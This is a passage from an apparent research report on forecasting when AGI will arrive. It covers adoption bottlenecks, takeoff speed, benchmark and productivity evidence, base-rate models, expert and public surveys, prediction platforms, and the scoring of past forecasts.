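In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also take the automation of AI research seriously enough to plan regular tests of it, a change of tone from the guide, which described the field as "nowhere close" to self-improving AI. They still think that human and organisational change will set the pace, and that AI is improving much faster on work a program can check than on open-ended work. In their first tests of open-ended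 AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written.

The concession on capabilities does little to weaken the case for a long delay, because that case never depended on slow progress in AI. New benchmark records are therefore not evidence against it. Evidence against it would be a hospital system or a government department reorganising itself around AI within a year or two.

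Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who point to an obstacle and stop there. For example, some people answer the claim that AI will soon cure most diseases by saying that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree, but ask whether simulated testing or different rules could make trials faster. On this view, the length of the delay is partly a political choice, so history alone isn't enough to estimate it.

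### How one slow step limits the whole

Suppose that producing one unit of something takes 100 hours of work, and AI makes 90 of those hours instant. Ten hours remain, so the same staff can produce at most ten times as much as before. Further improvement in the automated part makes no difference. In general:

gain in output = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes.

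| Share of work that AI speeds up | Gain if that share becomes 10 times faster | Gain if it becomes instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8-fold | 2-fold |
| 90% | 5.3-fold | 10-fold |
| 99% | 9.2-fold | 100-fold |

The tenfold gain also requires everyone who did the automated work to move to the remaining tenth. If only licensed inspectors can do that part, and they were already fully occupied, the product gets cheaper but output doesn't rise.

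Some steps take calendar time rather than labour. If discovering a drug took four years and testing it took six, instant discovery would cut the wait for the first new drug from ten years to six. Companies might test many more drugs at once, so the number of new drugs could eventually rise much more than the formula allows, but the wait for the first one matters more when forecasting a date.

The bottleneck argument is weaker than it first appears, for two reasons. First, a tenfold rise in output per hour is enormous. It would take about 116 years at 2% annual growth, and an economy that achieved it in twenty would be transformed, even if people still did a tenth of the old work. Second, the limit depends almost entirely on the last few tasks. Automating 99% of the work instead of 90% raises the limit from tenfold to a hundredfold, and full automation removes it. Full automation happens at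 Cotra's adequacy, when machines can manage without people. Forecasters who expect AI to reach adequacy across the economy therefore have little reason to accept a permanent limit, though they may still expect reaching it to take a long time.

### Takeoff speed

Cotra thinks much of the remaining disagreement about the risks of AI comes from different views of how long this delay will last. A decade ago, people argued over whether AGI was twenty years away or more than a hundred. By February 2026, many people who doubted the risks also expected AGI within ten years. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), she suggests that they expect AI to take much longer after that to transform the physical world.

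She proposes measuring takeoff by the pace of physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. If AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields in 2028, how many years of progress, at the old human pace, would those fields make each calendar year?

On the fast view, AI improves itself for some months while physical technology hardly changes. Then, within months or even days, it produces inventions that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, the feedback also needs machines to take over the physical production of chips, power and everything else AI depends on. People would see signs of this before AI could fully replace scientists, and the world would become unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect no takeoff, and that they think automated science might make research modestly faster or merely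 keep it from slowing down.

These views imply very different conclusions for the same arrival date. A country with a six-month lead in AI might dominate all others if AI could do centuries of weapons research in that time. If AI sped up science only slightly, the lead would matter about as much as a six-month lead in any other industry.

The length of the delay also depends on what the forecaster means by AGI. Cotra notes that people with the shortest forecasts, a year or two, disproportionately have a milder kind of AGI in mind. A weaker system arrives sooner but leaves more to automate, so part of the apparent delay comes from the definition. Adding a short delay based on a strict definition to an early date based on a lenient one would be a mistake.

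One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI could do much of the work of adoption. Electric motors couldn't redesign the factory, but a sufficiently capable AI could study a firm's procedures, write the software that connects its systems and train its staff. OpenAI already sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to do some of this, and AI could potentially automate their work too. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, make a related point about jobs. The electronic calculator replaced people who calculated for a living, but it couldn't do the jobs they moved into. AI with general cognitive skills could learn new jobs as they appeared.

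How much AI shortens the delay depends on how much of the delay is work and how much is waiting. Suppose reorganisation would take twenty years at the human pace, with fifteen years of planning, programming and training and five of waiting for laws, trials and construction. If AI did the work ten times faster, the total would fall to 6.5 years. If five years were work and fifteen were waiting, it would fall only to 15.5 years. Nobody has measured the proportions for a whole economy, and they must vary a great deal. A new software company has few old procedures to replace, while a hospital has many and needs permission to change some of them.

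*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects to the use of history itself. AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that doesn't establish that AI will keep following the path of earlier technologies. This is a fair criticism of any fixed forty-year estimate, though it doesn't provide a shorter one.

Some important effects also need very little diffusion. AI companies can adopt their own models at once, so feedback in AI research could progress much faster than change elsewhere. A cyberattack that uses AI can harm victims who haven't adopted AI themselves.

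### The evidence by December 2026

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI on complete freelance projects instead of short exercises. Its 240 projects include architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

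The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026. The last column below applies the bottleneck formula. It assumes that AI instantly completes the projects it succeeds at, that people do the rest from scratch, that all projects are equally long, and that checking takes no time.

| Date of result | Best AI system | Projects completed to standard | Largest possible gain in output |
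|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 1.03-fold |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | 1.2-fold |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 1.7-fold |

The July figures come from *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese technology outlet's report on the Center for AI Safety's update, and the November score comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This is very fast progress on work that clients once paid for, and it weakens any claim that AI is improving only at artificial tests. Better models account for only part of the gain. By July the evaluators had added a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, three-quarters of the median price of the human work.

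A score of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote work. The index leaves out projects that involve talking to clients or working in a team, which are among the most likely bottlenecks in an ordinary job. Projects also differ in value. In October 2025, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these made up only 1.2% of the total value. Evaluators needed about eleven minutes to judge each result, but they could compare it with a professional's finished version. A client would have to identify the failures without one.

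In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that staff at Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. The best models met 65% of the requirements on average in October, so someone would still have to find and fix the remaining problems. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, and none reached the standard for an employee. Epoch is one small research organisation, so these results may not apply elsewhere.

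The freelance market offers a check on the index. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (November 2026), a study with the freelance platform Upwork, finds that demand is shifting between kinds of work and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and more hours, which doesn't look like AI simply replacing freelancers. But the study came out a day after Fable 5.2, which completes two in five projects, so its data can't include any response to that model.

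Adoption has risen much more slowly than the scores. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that *Fortune* reported in December 2026, and among computing and publishing firms the share is above 60%. Every firm counts equally in the overall figure, whatever its size. Large firms use AI more, so well over a quarter of workers are probably in firms that use it. A firm that drafts a few emails with AI also counts the same as one that has rebuilt its business around it.

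Surveys of workers give some idea of the depth of adoption. Gallup found that 50% of US employees had used AI at work in the last quarter of 2025, and that 13% used it daily. By the third quarter of 2026, the figures were 53% and 16%. The best Remote Labor Index score rose more than sixfold between October 2025 and July 2026. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a score that starts near zero can multiply easily, but the contrast is what we would expect if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. Daily use is the more informative Gallup measure, though someone can use AI every day without their organisation changing how it works.

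Productivity statistics reflect capability even less directly. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown 2.1% in a year, at the low end of the range of growth rates over the previous two years. That rules out a very large effect from AI so far, because if AI had doubled the output of even a tenth of workers within the year, output per hour would have risen by about 10%.

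The figure can't rule out a modest effect. If the 16% of employees who use AI daily had each become 10% more productive over two years, and were otherwise typical workers, they would have added about 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Ordinary changes in the economy could hide that. The data also end in September, before the release of the strongest current models. Above all, low early productivity growth can't show whether a transformation is delayed or will never come, since an observer of electric power in 1900 would have seen much the same thing.

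## Using base rates and panels of forecasters

The dates given so far all depend on someone's account of how AI progresses and how people adopt it. A forecaster who distrusts such accounts can start from a base rate, which is how often people have achieved comparable things in the past. They can also collect the judgements of many people who each weigh the evidence in their own way.

### Laplace's rule

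The simplest base rate for AGI uses only the fact that people have been trying to build it since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth founded the field, and haven't yet succeeded.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what to conclude from a record like this, using the sunrise as an example. Suppose an observer knows only that the sun has risen on each of the last n days, and began by treating every daily chance of a sunrise, from 0 to 1, as equally believable. The chance that it rises tomorrow is then (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is the share of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days, one with a sunrise and one without.

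No one has built AGI yet, so after n years of attempts, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of success in the next year at 1/(n + 2). *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to the 64 years up to 2020, which gives a chance of 1/66 for the following year and 20% for the period to 2036. In 2026, after 70 years of failure, the rule gives 1/72 for the next year and 12% for the next ten years.

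Davidson thinks these figures are much too high. The rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years, but ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long each attempt lasts. The chance of success in the first ten years rises to 99% if an attempt lasts a month instead of a year, and falls to 83% if it lasts two years.

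### A lower starting chance

Davidson's solution is to replace the 50% with a first-year chance of 1/N, which the forecaster chooses by looking at comparable projects. After n years without success:

chance of success in the next year = 1 / (N + n)

chance of success within the next m years = m / (N + n + m − 1)

The longer formula comes from multiplying the chances of failing in each of the m years. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2.

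Davidson's central choice for N is 300. With n = 70, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/370, or about 0.27%. Over ten years it is 10/379, or 2.6%.

Past failure lowers an estimate much less when the starting chance is low. Seventy years without success cut Laplace's yearly estimate from 50% to 1.4% but cut Davidson's only from 0.33% to 0.27%, because someone who expected the work to take centuries has no reason to be surprised by seventy years of failure. Researchers' past failure is therefore weak evidence that AGI is far off. In this framework, a very low forecast has to come mainly from an initial belief that AGI would take many hundreds of years.

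The full formula, 1/(N + n/v), has another input, v, which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Davidson considers values from 0.5 to 1 reasonable, and the choice makes little difference. When N is 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 3.6% if v is 0.5 and 4.2% if v is 1.

### What to compare AGI with, and how to count attempts

The choice of N makes a large difference. Davidson drew on four groups of comparisons. The last column of this table gives the formula's result for the ten years from 2026.

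| Comparison | Record | First-year chance | Chance of AGI within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build | 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years | 1/300, but possibly as low as 1/3,000 or as high as 1/50 | 2.6% (0.3–7.8%) |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | About ten under way, with fewer than 0.5 expected to succeed in a decade | Below 1/100 | Below 5.6% |
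| Developments that transformed work and society | Two in history | Below 1/130 | Below 4.8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 open conjectures solved each year | 1/170 | 4.0% |

None of these is a close match for AGI. The list of 11 technologies leaves out fields that failed, so Davidson lowered the central estimate. The conjectures have the best data, but proving a theorem is not much like building a machine that can do any mental work. Davidson thinks a reasonable person could choose an N at least three times higher or lower.

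What counts as an attempt matters almost as much. Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4% if each calendar year is an attempt, 8% if each attempt is a given percentage increase in the total work researchers have done, and 15% if it is a given percentage increase in the computation used for the largest AI systems.

Counting attempts by computation instead of calendar years puts more of them in the next decade relative to the past, because research inputs have been growing faster than before. Suppose computation doubled every two years for sixty years and now grows fourfold a year. If each doubling is one attempt, the past sixty years contain thirty attempts and the next ten contain twenty, or two-thirds as many. If each calendar year is one attempt, the next ten years contain only a sixth as many as the past sixty.

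Davidson combined the three units, put some weight on AGI being impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave chances from 1% to 18% by 2036.

A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, Epoch AI's guide to the report, objects that it makes no sense to talk about a "first trial" for AGI, let alone to give it a probability. Davidson accepts that the chance of success isn't constant from one attempt to the next. As a check, he built models in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. After a few decades, the yearly chances of success in these models were within a factor of two of the simple formula's. This is a good answer to the mathematical worry, but it doesn't make N any easier to choose.

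The method also leaves out all evidence about how close AI is to the goal. In 2021 Davidson thought this made the near-term forecasts too high, because the best systems were then nowhere near AGI. As of late 2026, most of the omitted evidence suggests that the near-term forecasts are too low.

Still, the base rate helps show how strong that evidence has to be. To move from 2.6% to an even chance of AGI within ten years, a forecaster needs evidence 37 times as likely if AGI will arrive in that time as if it won't. Starting from Laplace's 12%, a factor of seven is enough. METR's trends and the speed-up at Anthropic may together be that strong, but anyone who relies on them should be prepared to defend a factor of that size.

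### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel every month. The panel began in 2025 with about 340 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy research, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

The experts thought AGI was 80% likely to arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, their median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of arrival before 2040 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a median of 2047.

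Multiplying the experts' answers, as before, gives a rough overall forecast for each date:

| By the end of | If AGI comes before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, the chance of AGI passes 50% at around 2057, seven years later than the date that headlines usually give.

The panel thought AI was more likely to have large effects on society than to reach AGI. The institute asked how AI would rank in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver created to compare the impact of technologies. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10, which is close to the usual definition of transformative AI. They gave only a 20% chance of AGI by about the same date.

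A few very high answers raise an average more than a median, which may explain part of the difference. But the answers are also consistent with Karnofsky's view that AI could transform society before it matches people at everything. The forecast of 35% by 2040 is more relevant for someone who wants to know when society will change.

The panel's expectations also rose between mid-2025 and spring 2026. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level went from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

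A median can also hide a wide spread. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked, cites an earlier survey wave about the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving one by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less.

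### How the question changes the answer

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. The forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, but the survey is still the best evidence of how much a question's wording affects the answers, because respondents received randomly assigned versions of the questions.

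The median of 2047 mentioned earlier was for "high-level machine intelligence", which covers every task, and the median of 2116 was for "full automation of labour", which covers every occupation. Respondents to both versions of the question were told to consider only what was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap of almost seventy years, but the questions differed in other ways. Only the task version told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation version first asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then asked people to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon may make full automation seem further away. Some people may also have pictured robots when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".

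The form of the question also affected the estimates. Half the respondents gave a probability for each year on a list, while the others gave a year for each probability on a list. The

 first group's answers implied a 50% chance of machine intelligence within 34 years, compared with 17 years for the second group. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so the survey's 2047 date is a compromise between about 2040 and 2057.

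The overall date also seems only loosely connected to what researchers expect AI to do next. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a year that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the median date for machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for 32 specific tasks moved by an average of only one year. If researchers based their overall forecasts on specific abilities, the two would probably have moved by more similar amounts.

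Older surveys are another reason for caution. In Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), experts gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040–2050. Sarma and colleagues describe a tendency, found in a limited set of past predictions, to put AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when the prediction is made. The 2023 survey's median was 24 years away, and so was the institute's headline median in 2026. This may be a coincidence, since the two questions used different definitions. But if forecasters had been expecting one event at a fixed date, the 2026 median should have been fewer years away than the 2023 one.

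Survey results also depend on who replies. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of researchers at two leading conferences, found that respondents were less cited than non-respondents and more likely to work in universities. Such surveys may therefore under-represent researchers at the companies building the largest models.

### Anthropic's staff and the US public

In *The AI expectations gap* (August 2026), Sacher, Cotter and colleagues compared how 1,334 staff at the AI company Anthropic and 10,980 US adults answered mostly the same questions.

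| Expectation for 2030 | Anthropic staff | US public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 91% | 39% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of the respondent's current work | Over half | 5% of workers |

The groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly in how fast they expected it to improve. In both groups, people who thought AI would do more of their own job expected more unemployment.

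The two samples aren't quite comparable. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the work, the public sample came from people who had signed up for online surveys, weighted to resemble the adult population. The public could answer "don't know", while staff could skip a question but didn't have that option. Depending on the question, 12–21% of the public chose "don't know", and the analysis left those answers out. If a fifth chose it on the Nobel question, the 39% amounts to 31% of all the adults who answered. When the public survey was repeated in September, 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, up from 39%.

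Anthropic's staff have better information than the public because they can see work on models before release and they use AI heavily. Among staff, 59% said AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work.

But people who expect rapid progress are more likely to want a job at an AI company, and their employer benefits if investors expect rapid progress too. The survey can't separate what staff have learned at Anthropic from what they believed before they joined. To do that, someone would have to ask new employees on their first day and again a year later.

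### Prediction platforms

Metaculus is a forecasting website that combines predictions, which anyone can submit. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* explains that the site also scores participants on their accuracy, which encourages them to update their predictions as news arrives.

Sarma and colleagues put the site's median for AGI at about 2033 in early 2026, down from about 2070 in 2020. *AGI Timelines* (2026), a newsletter, reports a February 2026 median of 2031, with a 25% chance by 2027. Both figures predate METR's findings about Anthropic. The site's February median for "weakly general" AI, a lower standard, was around 2027. The site once predicted weak human-like AI for January 2026, but none had appeared by the end of that month.

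These dates are much earlier than those from the institute's panel, partly because of the definitions. A platform has to settle each question in a way that participants can check, so it replaces AGI with a list of specific achievements, which is usually easier to satisfy than the broad idea. Participants also choose which questions to answer, and people who are excited about AI may be more drawn to questions about AGI.

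Having forecasters bet money doesn't necessarily solve these problems. In a prediction market, a bet on a distant date ties up the stake for years, so few people have a reason to trade. Sarma and colleagues warn that with so few traders, someone with an interest in AI companies could cheaply move the price to influence opinion.

A forecast that leaves its terms undefined is worse than one that defines them narrowly. In the *State of AI Report 2026*, the investor Nathan Benaich makes nine predictions for the next twelve months, the last of which is simply "AGI 2027". *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) asks how anyone will score that prediction, since the report doesn't define AGI.

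### Why the panel and the modellers are two decades apart

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The institute's experts gave AGI only about a 20% chance by the end of 2039.

Differences in definition explain some of this, but probably not much, because the two milestones require broadly similar abilities. In setting its dates, the AI Futures Project assumed that nobody would slow development, while the institute's panelists had to allow for wars, regulation and deliberate pauses. The panelists also answered six months earlier, before METR's assessment of Anthropic, so a new survey might well produce earlier dates.

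Selection probably matters as well. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 has a much stronger reason to spend years modelling it than someone who expects it in 2060, and people who work on the same model tend to share assumptions. But working in AI doesn't by itself lead people to forecast early dates. In the panel's first three waves, industry experts gave similar forecasts to economists and policy researchers, and Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation.

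A better explanation is that the two groups expect different rates of progress, even over the next few years. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would have a task horizon of eight hours at 80% success. The median answer was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. When the survey opened, the best horizon was 1.5 hours, so AI needed about 2.4 doublings to reach eight hours. At METR's original rate of seven months per doubling, it would get there in September 2027.

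The experts did expect roughly that rate at first. Their median for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, which requires a doubling about every seven months. Reaching eight hours from there takes only 1.2 more doublings, so a date of 2030 implies a doubling time of two to three years.

If both rates continue, they give very different dates for AI reaching an 80% horizon of one working year, the threshold Kokotajlo set for an automated coder in April 2026. At the slower rate, which the experts' answers imply, AI reaches that horizon around 2050. The faster calculation can start from Claude Mythos Preview, whose 80% horizon METR put at 3 hours 6 minutes while the survey was still open. If the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, METR's rate for models since 2023, it reaches a working year in about 2029.

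The panelists probably didn't extrapolate in this way, and the close match with their AGI date is partly luck. They may also have given one answer more thought than the other. But the calculation shows that a disagreement about the next few doublings can produce a gap of two decades, even if everyone agrees on the definition. METR can check both groups' predictions about those doublings within a few years.

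## Scoring past forecasts and combining methods

Past accuracy is one guide to how far to trust the panel and the modellers. Nobody can score their AGI dates yet, but forecasters have also made many shorter-range predictions about AI, and some of those can now be checked.

### How to score a probability

A forecast of 30% is neither right nor wrong on its own, whatever happens. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score such forecasts, now known as the Brier score:

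score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 1. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Three years earlier, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the superforecasters score (0.023 − 1)², or 0.955, and the experts score 0.835. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

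Forecasters can't expect to improve their Brier score by exaggerating. If the true chance of an event is q, the expected score is:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on the forecaster's answer, and the first is zero only if p equals q. For an event with a true chance of 30%, an honest answer has an expected score of 0.21, and an answer of 10% has one of 0.25.

A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because an event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. Averages over many questions are more informative, provided the questions don't all depend on the same thing.

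### The record since 2022

The olympiad forecasts came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which also supplied the slow growth rates in Hadshar's rerun of Epoch AI's model. The tournament had 169 participants and 172 questions, of which 38 now have answers. On four AI questions, including the olympiad one, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%.

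If the four questions were independent, these results would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But AI that improves faster than expected at mathematics will probably do so on other tests too, so the four misses are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world had by 2024, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The typical individual didn't beat either of two simple rules, assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it didn't beat extending the trend either. Many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favored the simple rules, but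 the result still somewhat supports starting an AI forecast from a measured trend.

People who follow AI closely have done better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey of 421 people, mostly recruited through an AI newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were close on some benchmarks and wrong in both directions on others:

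| Quantity | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

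Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest. Accurate benchmark forecasts are therefore weak evidence for an early arrival date, since people who agree about next year's test scores can still disagree about what those scores mean for AGI.

The errors were more one-sided over the following year. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders had expected slightly faster progress than occurred, so Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

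Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he expected the best FrontierMath score to be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026. He says he made many of his errors because he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He had often chosen a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress continued on the new trend.

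Forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. In December 2024, over a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd gave a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

Even forecasters with good records were surprised. Cotra, who came third among the 421 people in the 2025 survey, forecast in January that the task horizon would be 24 hours by the end of 2026. She gave a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours, a range less than one and a half doublings wide. By March she was guessing more than 100 hours. However, it may be impossible to score either forecast, because METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons that long.

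Todd's review covers one unusually fast period, and its questions are mostly about benchmarks and revenue. He and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now. An analysis for Open Philanthropy similarly found that participants in an earlier Metaculus tournament had underestimated benchmark progress but overestimated growth in computing power and in the volume of research and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. A forecaster who corrects for past underestimates should therefore adjust forecasts of capabilities more than forecasts of social change.

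### Forecasts that came too early

Over a longer period, the best-known errors are in the other direction, from forecasts that expected progress too soon. In 1957 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years for a computer to beat the champion in a match. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". He gave no probability, so his forecast has no exact Brier score, but a probability of 90% would have scored 0.81.

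Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The most common predictions were 15 to 25 years ahead. Fifteen of the 95 had already failed, and these had much the same pattern of predicted waiting times as the rest, which Armstrong and Sotala took as a sign that newer forecasters might be repeating old mistakes. They also tested the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, and found no support for it.

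Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions looked just like other people's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Armstrong then regrouped the data and found that 54% of predictions by AGI researchers put AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers, 47% by futurists and 13% by everyone else. So the groups do differ, and AGI researchers gave some of the earliest dates. Each group has so few predictions that the exact percentages mean little.

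Some recent predictions were also too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions, had settled five of its twelve by August 2026 and marked four as missed:

- Geoffrey Hinton's, that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021.
- Dario Amodei's, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk's, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
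- Sam Altman's, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The one success was a prediction of the olympiad gold medal.

The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its 20% success rate doesn't apply to forecasts in general. It also marks a prediction as missed whether the event comes a year late or never. That is how Amodei, Musk and Altman can all miss their deadlines on the site, while in Todd's review company leaders expected progress to be only slightly faster than it was. An Anthropic forecast will soon provide a larger test. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, as Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, noted.

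A detailed scenario can be scored by comparing its pace with that of actual events. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) did this for each measurable prediction in *AI 2027* and estimated that progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's speed. By August 2026 the group put the figure at 70–90%. The group was grading its own work, and the result depends on how it groups the predictions. In the first review, averaging the categories gave 58–66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75–84%, because nearly half of the predictions concerned computing power. The August review also dropped some of the older predictions, so part of the increase may come from the change of method.

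### Why revisions should be hard to predict

Forecasters revise their dates often, and newspapers tend to treat each revision as a trend. But a forecaster who expects to raise a probability next month has a reason to raise it today. In symbols, where A is the event and E is a piece of news:

P(A) = P(E) × P(A if E) + P(not E) × P(A if not E)

Suppose a test next month is equally likely to go well or badly, and a forecaster would put the probability of AGI by 2030 at 60% after a good result and 20% after a bad one. Today's forecast should be 40%. The probability will change next month, but the expected change is zero.

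Increases and decreases don't have to be equally common, however. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each year. The chance that it arrives within five years is then 41%. If a year passes without it, the chance for the remaining four years is 34%. So the forecaster has a 90% chance of lowering the estimate to 34% and a 10% chance of raising it to 100%, and the average, weighted by these chances, is still 41%. The median date also moves a year later with every year that passes without AGI. A slow drift towards later dates therefore doesn't prove that the forecasts were bad, but a forecaster whose date has receded for decades should suspect that the yearly chance was too high.

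The *AI 2027* team has published an unusually full history of its forecast revisions, which makes a test possible. The table shows median dates for AGI as reconstructed by the AI Futures Project, and the last row is the project's April 2026 update.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
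| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Both forecasters moved later during 2025 and earlier in 2026, so assuming that the latest direction would continue would have been wrong at both turning points. The passage of time explains only a little of the 2025 move. Kokotajlo's median moved about three and a half years later in the twelve months to January 2026, partly because colleagues persuaded him with a new model and partly because progress was slower than he had expected. Others also moved later in response to slower progress. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt judged AGI before 2029 substantially less likely than before.

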